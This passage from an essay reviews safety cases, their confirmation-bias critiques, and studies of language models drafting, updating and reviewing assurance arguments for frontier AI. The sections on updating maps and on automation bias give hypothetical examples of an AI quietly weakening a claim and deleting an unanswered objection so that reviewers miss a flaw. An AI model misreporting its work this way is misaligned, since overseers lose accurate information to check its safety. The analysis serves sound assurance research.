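One of Haddon-Cave's complaints was about safety cases in general. He thought their authors tended to argue that a system was safe when they should have asked why it might not be. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, and having front-line staff help write them. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later reviewed and rejected the idea. They cite this against Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers of frontier AI read a risk case alongside the safety case. The objection isn't very strong, because the ministry was considering a replacement for the safety case,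 whereas Clymer and colleagues wanted a second document that argued the other side.

Haddon-Cave didn't want to abolish safety cases. He called them "invaluable" when people use them properly, and his proposal kept the basic idea.

### Leveson's argument and the replies

In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe and to read ambiguous information as support. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will mostly look for evidence that it is.

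Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, demonstrates the bias with an exercise he describes in Embedded's *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, which follow the rule that each number must be larger than the last, and asks them to work out the rule by proposing further numbers. They usually try 12, 14 and 16, hear that all three fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. They discover the real rule only when somebody tries a number that their guess says should fail, such as 137.

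The most detailed reply to Leveson is *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review named after her paper. Its author, Peter Wilkinson, is a consultant who had worked for Britain's offshore safety regulator and was the main architect of Australia's. He accepts Leveson's point about bias but argues that a competent regulator has to challenge every safety case rigorously, which he says already happens offshore in both countries. He adds that prescriptive rules have a similar problem, since they encourage a company to believe it is safe because it has followed them.

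Wilkinson also disputed Leveson's evidence. She had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates", but she gave no source. He referred readers to official North Sea figures, but these start in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory there, so they can't show whether accidents fell when the rules changed. He also cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how hazards were identified and controlled. In some companies, writing the safety case was the first time anyone had examined the operations so systematically. But Vectra reviewed the *perceived* benefits of safety cases, and people's impressions are open to the same bias.

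Wilkinson thought Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which he considered a badly flawed example of the method. That is fair, but Nimrod shows that appointing a challenger isn't enough. QinetiQ was there to give independent advice, and the case was still accepted.

Another reply is that explicit reasons are easier to attack. A critic can test a written argument step by step, but can do little with an engineer's bare assertion that an aircraft is safe. This is true, and it is how outside reviewers found so much wrong with DeepMind's scheming case. But writing out the reasons helps critics find flaws in those reasons more than it helps them find evidence that the author never looked for.

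The same distinction limits another defence of safety cases. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a mailing-list exchange with Leveson and others, Peter Ladkin (2014) cited a study in which confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. Ladkin, who had taught reasoning for decades, added in another message that he hadn't noticed the bias systematically affecting how trained students assessed arguments. If he is right, reviewers can judge an argument fairly once they have it, but Leveson's concern applies earlier, when the author decides what to look for. In the same exchange, White (2014), who had written several safety cases, admitted setting out to argue that a system was safe but questioned whether this counted as bias, though the label probably doesn't matter if the author stops looking too soon.

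### Hobbs's experiment and the QNX safety cases

If arguing for safety causes bias, some notations might make it worse than others. Hobbs tested experimentally whether notation affects the structure of the arguments people build, but the abstract of his 2015 paper doesn't give the participants, the task or the result. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) cited the experiment as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. It would be unwise to choose a notation on this basis, because his own description is cautious and doesn't include the size of the effect or which notation did better.

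Hobbs's account of the safety cases at his own company, QNX, is more informative. Between 2010 and 2016, QNX prepared six cases for its operating system, which runs in cars, trains and medical devices. Each time, it wrote one version in GSN for the auditors and another as a Bayesian network for its own engineers. The auditors accepted all six. For the 2018 case, QNX kept GSN but combined it with eliminative argumentation, which starts from the claim that the system is unsafe. The engineers found more than twenty problems that were missing from the earlier cases. Some were trivial, but others took so long to fix that QNX had to send thirteen formal requests to its certifier.

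One problem concerned an automatic check that programmers had to run on new code, publishing the results whenever they submitted code for review. In earlier years, QNX had asked whether programmers followed this process. They had said yes, and a spot check supported their answer. In 2018, QNX asked whether they could think of any occasion when someone hadn't followed it. Some replied that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the programmer didn't always publish new results with the revised version. They had been worried about this for some time but hadn't thought it serious enough to report.

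This evidence counts against blaming GSN, because the engineers were still using it when they found the problems, and the Bayesian networks had missed them too. The important change was in the question the engineers asked. QNX had no comparison group, and any new method might have found something, but after six earlier rounds, another ordinary round seems unlikely to have found twenty problems. Hobbs notes that normal audits could have found all the examples he describes but did not.

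*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) similarly argues that people can improve safety cases substantially without new notations or tools. In his interview, Hobbs also recommends agreeing the argument with everyone who has a stake in it before anyone collects evidence. He asks them, "If I had the evidence for this argument, would that convince you?" If Model M's developer had asked an outside security expert whether ten failed attempts per task would be convincing, the expert would probably have asked for more.

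### A tidy map with a missing branch

Haddon-Cave's speech endorses a list of seven traps by the GSN expert Tim Kelly, including the "illusion of pictures". Kelly warned that complex, colourful diagrams in GSN or CAE dazzle people and make both their makers and viewers overconfident. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts that were yards long. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) says that GSN removes ambiguities found in ordinary text but does not show that the argument is good. Kelly and Haddon-Cave were describing what they had seen, so we don't know how common or how strong the illusion is.

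Model M shows how a map can get worse at revealing a gap as its author adds detail. In the first GSN version, goal G4 (the tasks cover the routes to harm) had an "undeveloped" marker. Suppose the developer now fills in that branch:

- **Goal G4:** (c) The tasks cover the routes to harm.
  - **Goal G5:** The tasks cover finding security flaws.
    - **Solution Sn3:** List of 40 tasks.
  - **Goal G6:** The tasks cover writing malware.
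    - **Solution Sn4:** List of 25 tasks.
  - **Goal G7:** The tasks cover moving through a network undetected.
    - **Solution Sn5:** List of 15 tasks.

Every goal now has support, and the marker is gone. But no task involves deceiving a company's staff, which may be the easiest route for a novice. GSN's symbol for an unfinished branch can't mark a branch that nobody has thought of. A reviewer of the first version would have asked what the routes to harm were, but a reviewer of this one may check only whether the 80 tasks are good.

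A prose report could have the same omission, but three neat boxes side by side look more like a complete set.

### One test under many boxes

Maps usually divide an argument into branches, which makes the branches look independent. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a real safety case in which this caused trouble. After the case was issued, somebody discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every result obtained with that equipment. The results appeared in many parts of the argument, and nothing on the map connected them.

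As a remedy, Hobbs and colleagues attached details to each piece of evidence, including who produced it, who approved it and when, and what equipment they used. They tried this on an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. A program then searched for suspicious patterns and found that a reviewer called Jane Green, who wouldn't appear on an ordinary map, had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other test reports, and doubting her approvals cut the calculated confidence in the top claim by about two-thirds. That figure depends on people's estimates of confidence, but the warning would be useful even if the figure were far off.

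Entering the details by hand was tedious, and there is no obvious limit on which details to include, since a faulty component from a supplier could also affect several tests. Hobbs and colleagues expect the method to be practical only where software can collect the details automatically.

Suppose Model M's developer supports (b), the claim that the testers drew out the model's full ability, with two sets of results, one from its own testers and one from an outside team. Each set has a 10% chance of being misleading, and either would be enough alone. If the two are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But suppose the outside team borrowed the developer's test software, and there is a 5% chance that a bug in it cuts off every attempt before the model can finish. Then the chance that both sets are misleading is at least 5%. The map would look the same either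 way, with two circles under one goal.

### Vague boxes, shallow checks and old maps

A box has room for only a short sentence, so authors are tempted to write one that sounds better than the facts. In a typical example of another of Kelly's traps, the "approximation to the truth", a GSN goal reads "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less straightforward. The word "identified" leaves out any hazard that the author missed, and "acceptably" leaves unclear who accepted the risk. Above the Nimrod log, that goal would have been false, but a reader could have discovered this only by opening the log. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid recommended arguing that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe, and listing the areas that still need work.

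An auditor can also check the layout of a safety case without judging its content. Haddon-Cave found that military audits tended to look at how people had produced a safety case rather than whether it was right. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, had earlier told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999 that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

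Maps may make this habit worse, because software can check their structure in seconds and report no errors. This check is useful, but it would also find no errors in the map of Model M with the missing branch. An auditor with little time or little knowledge of the system could easily report a clean structural check as though it were a finding about safety.

Maps also go out of date. Hobbs and colleagues write that developers tend to freeze a safety case once the product has its certificate, although the evidence can weaken afterwards. Their example is an autonomous car that recognises traffic lights reliably after many hours of driving in the United States and Europe, and then encounters Québec's lights, which are horizontal and can be square. The map looks the same because the argument's structure hasn't changed, but the driving tests now support less than the safety case's author thought.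 Long prose documents go out of date too, but an outdated map may be more misleading, because a reader can take in the whole conclusion at a glance without seeing the date of any of the evidence.

### How little anyone has tested

Nimrod is one accident, so it can't show whether safety cases do more good than harm overall. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research that could. All three work at York, where GSN originated, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The main study they found, from 2017, relied on published literature and interviews about people's own experience. Habli and his colleagues considered reports of successful large projects "little more than detailed anecdotes".

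It is hard to study whether safety cases improve safety because serious accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and few managers would pay for two complete safety processes on the same system so that researchers could compare them. A safety case also takes money and attention that could have gone to other safety work, so researchers need to compare it with those alternatives, not just show that it does some good.

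Habli and colleagues suggest that researchers first set out how a safety case is supposed to change what engineers do, and then look for evidence of each step. They sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed table of hazards, and the free-text summary that an aviation standard already requires. Researchers would use interviews and observation to see which of the three gave engineers the best understanding of how the software could contribute to an accident. They would then count software-related safety events over five years of operation.

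The paper also predicts that a clearer argument might make very little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system, but reduce safety events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. Engineers already understand brakes well, so they have less to learn from laying out the argument. If this is right, frontier AI should benefit more than most technologies because it is so new. But too much formality could cancel the benefit by making the argument harder to discuss and by hiding uncertainties that don't fit the notation. Nobody has run the study, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that it would be expensive.

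The "crisis" in their subtitle is one of legitimacy. Researchers keep proposing new notations and tools. Companies either ignore them, and perhaps miss an improvement, or adopt them without knowing whether they help. Habli and colleagues conclude that supporters can't yet show that safety cases work, not that safety cases fail.

### Greenblatt's objection to safety cases for AI

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases are the wrong tool for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. This is close to Leveson's concern. A company that has to argue that its system is safe may start to believe the argument, or may run only the tests that fit it.

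Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is describing a safety case done badly. They say a proper one brings together evidence about risk, so a developer shouldn't have to choose between the two. They think his criticism does apply to much of the current work on AI, which could become another example of paper safety. Bowen and colleagues had suggested that a developer needs only one compelling safety case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply in a similar way that under the Ministry of Defence's rules, people keep re-evaluating a system until it goes out of service.

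This is a good answer to the claim that safety cases *must* distort thinking, but a weaker one to the claim that they usually will. When BAE Systems was working on Nimrod, safety engineers already recommended developing the case alongside the system and keeping it up to date, yet Haddon-Cave still found military safety cases unread on shelves. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to want a favourable conclusion and less experience of writing safety cases than the defence industry had.

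Greenblatt's alternative doesn't remove the problem either. Somebody still has to decide what the evidence shows, and that involves an argument whether or not anyone writes it down. When Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about automated research, the difficulty was in what it inferred from their answers. A developer could reduce the risk of bias by publishing the evidence and letting outsiders write the argument, but they would need much more information than developers currently release.

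## How well language models write, update and criticise maps

Language models can draft, revise and criticise a map much faster than people, which would help a developer that releases a new AI system every few months. In published tests, models filled in templates fairly well when people supplied the facts, and they raised many of the same objections as safety engineers. But these tests don't show that models can build a sound argument or find the most important flaw in an argument. The tested models were also much less capable than those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

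### Filling in a pattern

Safety engineers often start from a pattern, which is a reusable argument with blanks. A pattern for inability arguments might look like this in GSN:

- **Goal:** {Model} gives {user} no meaningful help with {harm}.
  - **Strategy:** Argument over each step of {harm}.
    - **Goal:** {Model} failed {tasks for this step}. *(Repeat for each step)*
      - **Solution:** {Test logs}

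To use it for Model M, a writer would fill in "a novice" as the user and "a serious cyberattack" as the harm, then repeat the lower goal for each step of an attack. Much of this is clerical, so it is an obvious task to automate.

*SmartGSN* (2024) describes an online tool that uses a language model to write cases. The user supplies facts about the system and a pattern in a formal notation, and chooses either GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. The tool combines the facts and the pattern into a prompt, and the model returns a complete case that the user can refine.

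The result depends heavily on the pattern. The pattern above has no blanks for the number of attempts that testers and attackers would make, so a model could fill it in perfectly and leave the flaw in Model M's case hidden. Filling in such blanks would expose the flaw. A model may also invent a plausible entry when it lacks the facts, so the prompt should tell it to mark the entry "undeveloped" instead.

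### The Baidu Apollo study

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang tested this approach on the part of an open-source self-driving system that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. They first wrote a safety case for it by hand. They listed five functions, put the word "wrongly" in front of each to get possible malfunctions, and considered seven driving scenarios. From these they derived four safety goals, such as preventing collisions at intersections. They then filled in standard patterns for machine-learning systems to produce a GSN case of 38 items.

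Next, they had GPT-4o write a case for the same component, five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a brief one. The detailed prompt contained the pattern, an explanation of GSN, a worked example from another system, and facts from the researchers' own analysis. The brief prompt only asked for a safety case in the form of a tree. Three measures compared the results with the handwritten case, and on each of them 1 is a perfect match:

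| Measure | Detailed prompt | Brief prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.21 |

To measure similarity of meaning, a program turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors **a** and **b**:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

This is a crude measure for an argument. "The testers made enough attempts" and "The testers did not make enough attempts" would probably score as very similar, although one supports Model M's safety case and the other defeats it.

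The detailed prompt did much better largely because it contained the hazards and safety goals that the researchers had already worked out and used to build their own case. The experiment therefore tested whether GPT-4o could assemble an argument from prepared parts, which is useful but much easier than deciding what to argue. The low scores for the brief prompt don't prove that those cases were bad, since a good argument could be organised quite differently from the researchers' own.

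A close match to the handwritten case is also a good sign only if that case is sound. Odu and colleagues assumed that all obstacles act independently, although drivers brake for pedestrians. They required an average prediction error of no more than 0.001 metres, which seems unachievable for a pedestrian's position. They also assumed that nobody had detected any erroneous behaviour in the component. If any of these points reached the final case, a draft that questioned them would have scored lower than one that copied them. Odu and colleagues acknowledge that Baidu's engineers hadn't reviewed the handwritten case.

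Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people write good cases because they struggle with them or despite struggling. If engineers come to understand their system through that struggle, a finished draft from a model could leave them knowing less about it. The Apollo experiment avoided this problem because the researchers did their own analysis before GPT-4o wrote anything.

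### Boxes and links

A map can contain all the right claims and still connect them wrongly. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) looked for this problem in two collections of cases that GPT-4o wrote for systems that already had human-written ones. They paired each human-written item with a model-written one, then checked whether the model had linked its items in the same way as the human-written case.

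Ikhwantri and Marijan reported that GPT-4o recovered 75% of the human-written items in one collection and 99% in the other. The links matched much less well, scoring 0.50 and 0.18 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and completeness. They concluded that the model captured content more reliably than structure.

The figures for content are weaker evidence than they seem. The pairing method, as the paper defines it, sets no minimum similarity, so an item can be paired with one that has little to do with it. The score then depends mostly on how many items each case has. In the first collection, GPT-4o's cases averaged about 17 items and the human ones about 24, which would by itself give a score of roughly 71%. In the second, GPT-4o's cases were larger than the human ones, so nearly every human-written item could have a partner. The average similarity between texts was only about 0.1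 in the first collection and 0.04 in the second. If many of the pairs were poor, that could partly explain the low scores for links.

Ikhwantri and Marijan also had GPT-4o add the links between items afterwards, because the earlier studies had published only the items' text. A model that planned the whole argument at once might have done better.

The researchers also trained programs to tell GPT-4o's cases from human ones. The best were right about 97% of the time on a test set of 72 cases. GPT-4o had written 61 of those, so always answering "GPT-4o" would have been right 85% of the time. Of the 46 human-written cases in the whole dataset, 39 were safety trees for drones, which have a different format from GSN. The programs may have learned to recognise the format rather than how GPT-4o argues.

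It is still unclear whether model-written maps have systematically worse structure, but a wrong link can mislead reviewers. Suppose a model drafting Model M's map put the report on prompts and tools under G2 (Model M failed the test tasks) instead of G3 (the testers drew out its full ability). The report would appear to support G2, which doesn't need it, and a reviewer who successfully challenged the report would cast doubt on G2 instead of G3. People checking a model's draft should therefore check the links separately from the wording.

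### Keeping a map up to date

A frontier developer would have to change its safety case often, because it keeps training its models, running new tests and finding new uses for them. Here are some changes that might affect Model M's map, with a mistake that a person or a language model could make in handling each one:

| Change | Correct update | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains Model M further | Mark G2 and G3 as unsupported until testers repeat the tests | Change the version number and keep the old logs |
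| The new version completes one task | Mark G2 as false and G1 as unsupported | Reword G2 to "failed most of the test tasks" |
| Testers repeat every task 500 times | Add the new logs and a subgoal about attempts, and record the answer to defeater D1 | Delete D1, so that nobody can see the history |
| Criminals start using models to deceive companies' staff | Reopen G4, which concerns the routes to harm | Change nothing, because no test result has changed |

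Rewording G2 is the most worrying of these mistakes. The new claim is true and has evidence, and the map still looks tidy, but "failed most of the test tasks" is too weak to support G1. A model told to keep the map consistent might well make this edit, because it removes the contradiction with the least disruption.

Ordinary software can help update a map by flagging every claim that depends on evidence someone has marked as out of date, provided the map's links are correct. A language model would be more useful for noticing that a new report is relevant to a claim, or that a claim's wording no longer fits its evidence.

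Even a low error rate could be a problem. If a change affects 20 items and a model has an independent 95% chance of handling each one correctly, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Researchers have paid much more attention to writing and criticising maps than to updating them. Odu and colleagues followed a method that includes a phase for working out how a change affects the case, but they skipped it because they lacked the driving and simulation data. They described the result as a "static" safety case. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works and found proposals for writing arguments, suggesting defeaters and translating arguments into formal logic. They didn't list updating as a use.

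A test of updating would be easier to score than a test of criticism. Experimenters could change one fact about a system, list every item in the map that should change as a result, and count how many of those the model missed and how many other items it changed needlessly. They should also include some changes to the system that don't affect the map, because a model that rewrites much of the map after every update would give reviewers a lot of pointless work.

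### Suggesting defeaters

Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tested whether a model could find defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case. They told GPT-3.5 to act as an expert safety analyst and list all the defeaters for one claim at a time, without giving it any documents about the system. The claims came from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for whether a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. Together, the cases had 67 claims and 123 known defeaters.

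GPT-3.5 produced a full match for more than half of the known defeaters and a partial match for more than a third. It missed only 17. Two researchers judged the matches separately, and their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

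When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for more defeaters for the drone case, it produced five reasonable ones that weren't on their list. One was that the drone might drain its battery by repeatedly dodging something, such as attacking birds, which drones do encounter.

GPT-3.5's misses are more relevant to Model M, whose hidden weakness lies in an unstated assumption. Gohar and Lutz found that GPT-3.5 struggled with defeaters that challenge such assumptions. For example, one claim about the collider concerned the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The engineers had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might give a false reading, but GPT-3.5 took the choice of signal for granted.

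The experiment also measured mainly how many known defeaters GPT-3.5 found, and barely measured how many useless ones it produced. Gohar and Lutz mention that some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about budgets, but they don't say how many. A program that listed everything that could go wrong would also find most of the known defeaters. If a model produced ten doubts for each of the 67 claims and an engineer needed ten minutes to assess each doubt, the work would take more than 110 hours.

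### Automated reviews of whole cases

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had models review whole cases rather than only suggest doubts about single claims. The reviews followed Kelly's four stages, from comprehension to criticism. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash four GSN cases as structured prose. The cases were small, with 24 to 76 items each, and covered a car's lane management, Baidu Apollo, a pump for pain medication and instant-messaging software.

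The researchers tried three kinds of prompt: plain instructions, instructions with detailed steps, and instructions with both the steps and an example of a human review. They ran each combination of four models, four cases, four stages and three prompts five times, which produced 960 reviews.

Each review included a score for the case, from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The models' average scores were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models hardly agreed on individual scores. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 depending on the stage and the prompt. These figures may overstate how much the models disagreed, because there were only four cases and Fleiss' kappa treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 the same as one between 1 and 5. Still, a developer that wanted a favourable score could have chosen a model that gave one.

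One of the researchers then rated all 960 reviews by hand. (A senior colleague had helped set the guidelines by rating a sample.) These were the average ratings for usefulness with the fullest prompt, where 1 means totally useful and 5 means not useful:

| Stage of review | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Well-formedness | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
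| Expressive sufficiency | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Criticism and defeat | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

For three of the four models, the reviews were clearly most useful on well-formedness. A language model adds least at this stage because ordinary software can do many of the same checks, and the models weren't fully reliable at it. In the pump case, several items shared a label with another item. GPT-4.1 found all of these duplicates in at least one review, but the models often missed some, whereas a short program would find them all every time. The models also overlooked some goals explicitly marked as undeveloped.

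Some reviews were wrong. The pump case had two goals labelled G3, an unsupported one about giving too much medication and a supported one about giving too little. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the first as unsupported, but Gemini flagged both. Other reviews referred to items that weren't in the case.

The models also flagged problems with documents that the cases cited but the researchers couldn't supply. Yu and colleagues counted these problems as irrelevant because engineers on the project would already know what the documents contained. An outside reviewer of a frontier model might consider them relevant. If the developer has withheld the test logs, it is reasonable for the reviewer to object that they can't assess the claim without them.

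The best criticisms help a reviewer decide which document to open and what to look for, even if they don't establish a flaw. For Baidu Apollo, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that two goals relied on the same logs from operational testing, and that the logs might not cover both the design and the operation of the component, as the two goals required. A similar comment about the logs for Model M could lead a reviewer to the number of attempts.

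Yu and colleagues had no answer key, so they couldn't calculate how many real flaws the models found or how many objections were mistaken. The ratings are one expert's opinion of the reviews. Yu and colleagues concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them. The results fit that conclusion, but a test using deliberately planted flaws would have provided much stronger evidence.

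### Disagreement about what counts as a good defeater

An expert's rating is less reassuring if another expert would have given a different one. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined data from an earlier experiment by Viger and colleagues, in which GPT-4 wrote 172 defeaters for two safety cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other was for the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers separately scored how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. They gave 0 if the explanation was missing or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was low to moderate:

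| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Kappa is negative because the two reviewers agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance. They gave the same score to 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, or 56%. One gave the top score to 55 of them and the other to 50, so they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. Both reviewers thought that GPT-4 had explained most of its defeaters well, but they didn't agree on which ones it had explained badly.

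This agreement was much lower than the 0.81 that Gohar and Lutz reported, probably because the task was harder. Viger and colleagues' reviewers had to judge whether a defeater was any good, as someone reviewing a real safety case would need to, while Gohar and Lutz's judges had to decide whether a defeater matched one on a list.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to make the scoring more consistent by automating it. They trained programs mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored the same and tested them on defeaters the reviewers had scored differently. Their preferred program scored 0.84 out of 1 for accuracy. But this figure seems to count a match with either reviewer, which is easy to achieve when the reviewers disagree and nearly all the scores are 1 or 2. When compared with each reviewer separately, it scored between 0.43 and 0.69. The program also gave the top score for "why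 it matters" to 86 of the 92 defeaters in the test.

The paper reports that the program improved agreement by about 40%. The baseline was the two reviewers' agreement on defeaters chosen because they had disagreed about them, so it would have been easy to improve on. An automatic scorer could save time sorting objections, but it shouldn't be used to decide which ones people see.

### NASA's review of the evidence

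Graydon and Lehman, two researchers at NASA, examined whether there was scientific support for using language models for safety arguments. Of the 14 works they found, seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into a formal language. Some proposed more than one use. Only eight described any test of whether the idea worked, and these tests were of three kinds.

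**Knowledge checks.** Four works quizzed a model about safety case notations. One asked 13 questions about the rules, such as whether an item can have several children, and set six small exercises, such as drawing a goal with two subgoals. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers are in online manuals. Knowing a notation such as GSN also has little to do with knowing whether a system, such as a train's brakes, is safe.

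**Replication checks.** Six studies, including the collider experiment, tested whether a model could reproduce an argument or a set of defeaters that people had already written.

Some studies compared several models or prompts to see which came closest to a human-written example. These comparisons can help someone choose a prompt, but even the best of several models may not be good enough.

Graydon and Lehman are most critical of the replication checks. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have been repeating something it had seen. The examples were also small cases from academic papers, which leave out much of what real certification requires, and nobody had shown that they were good examples to copy. Reproducing one perfectly wouldn't show that a model could write a full safety argument for a new system, and Graydon and Lehman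 found no evidence that models could.

The same objections apply to the Apollo study. It used its own reference case, which reduces the risk that GPT-4o had already seen the case, but it also gave GPT-4o much of the analysis behind the case.

Graydon and Lehman also question what the defeaters in these studies add. Many published examples are hazards, such as a power failure, that engineers should already have considered in their hazard analysis. The birds that might attack a drone are another such hazard. A model that suggests such defeaters may be repeating the hazard analysis, and researchers should test whether it does this better or more cheaply than the usual methods. A defeater such as "Ten attempts are too few to show that the model can't do the task" is different, because it identifies a fault in the argument.

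They think that researchers should study the whole safety process, including the people in it, and they raise 14 questions about how language models might affect it. In condensed form, these ask what would happen to:

- the design of the system, and people's oversight of that design;
- the quality of the evidence that the argument cites, and whether anyone would look for more when necessary, notice evidence against a claim, or realise that an unusual system needs a different kind of evidence;
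- the argument itself, including whether it would be readable, familiar to its readers, detailed enough and in line with good practice;
- whether anyone would notice counterarguments, and how well people would assess the argument;
- the total cost of certification.

Cost was a motive in six of the 14 works. Graydon and Lehman doubt that the savings would be large, because the hard part of a safety case is the thinking, and automating some of the typing doesn't remove it. A model could raise costs if people had to check everything it wrote. They also think comparing a model with an unaided person isn't enough, because if a model is useful for having learned common patterns of argument and common defeaters, people with a printed list of them might do just as well.

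Some of their criticisms of language models are out of date. They describe the models as producing text without regard for whether it is true, and expect them to struggle with unusual situations. They cite a Google AI summary that answered a search about safety cases for programmable electronic systems with advice on masks and gloves. Current models make fewer such mistakes. But their criticism of the tests applies however good the models are, because a model that does very well on a published example may have already seen the answer.

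### What newer models might change

The newest model in these experiments, GPT-4.1, came out in spring 2025. Models have since become much better at long and difficult technical tasks, so newer ones would probably make fewer simple mistakes, such as missing a duplicate label or citing an item that doesn't exist. Bloomfield suggests that engineers now have to justify using AI for this work, but may in future have to justify not using it.

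It is harder to say whether newer models would be better at identifying which doubts matter. At the end of a review, somebody has to judge which doubts are serious enough to block a release, and none of these experiments measured how well a model does that. Measuring this would also be hard, since the two reviewers of GPT-4's defeaters often disagreed about which ones were good. A model that lists a hundred plausible doubts about Model M is much less useful if it can't identify the low number of attempts as one of the few that matter.

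Repeating the older experiments with current models would be easy, and Gohar and Lutz have published their materials. But a higher score would be hard to interpret, because the collider case and its defeaters have been public for longer and are more likely to be in a newer model's training data. A better test would use unpublished safety cases with planted flaws, including some unstated assumptions, and would count false alarms. It should also give some human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters, to see whether the model finds anything they miss.

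## Whether AI-maintained maps help or mislead reviewers

If an AI keeps the map of a safety case up to date, human reviewers will usually see the AI's version of the argument first. In recent experiments, AI assistance often helped people check the claims it showed them, especially when they could compare each claim with its source. There is much less evidence that it helps people notice what the AI left out. No published experiment seems to have compared reviews of a safety case with and without an AI-made map, so the nearest evidence comes from logic puzzles, court files, fact-checking and debates.

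### Wrong items and missing items

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output because a machine produced it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag.

Suppose Model M's developer trains it further, repeats the tests with ten attempts at each task, and has an AI update the map. The previous version included defeater D1, the objection that attackers would make far more attempts than the testers did. The AI produces this:

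- **Goal G1:** Model M gives a novice no meaningful help with a serious cyberattack. *(True)*
  - **Goal G2:** (a) The model failed the test tasks. *(True)*
    - **Solution Sn1:** New test logs.
  - **Goal G3:** (b) The testers drew out the model's full ability. *(True)*
    - **Solution Sn2:** Report on the testers' prompts and tools.
  - **Goal G4:** (c) The tasks cover the routes to harm. *(True; supporting items not shown here)*

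The new logs show that the model completed one task, so G2 is false. A reviewer who accepts the label on G2 makes an error of commission, but could correct it by opening the logs. The AI has also deleted D1, although nobody has answered it. Nothing on the map now prompts a reviewer to ask about the number of attempts, and failing to ask would be an error of omission. Every goal has support, so a program that checked the map's structure would find no problems.

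### The same AI reasoning as a map or as text

The closest experiment, *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people judge an AI's reasoning better when they see it as an argument map. The researchers had GPT-5.4 map the reasoning behind answers to puzzles, then made a text version of each map with headings and bullet points. Each of the 204 participants saw one format and one type of puzzle, either verbal logic or visual patterns. For each of 15 puzzles, they gave an answer, read the AI's reasoning and gave a final answer. The AI's reasoning led to a wrong answer in five of the 15.

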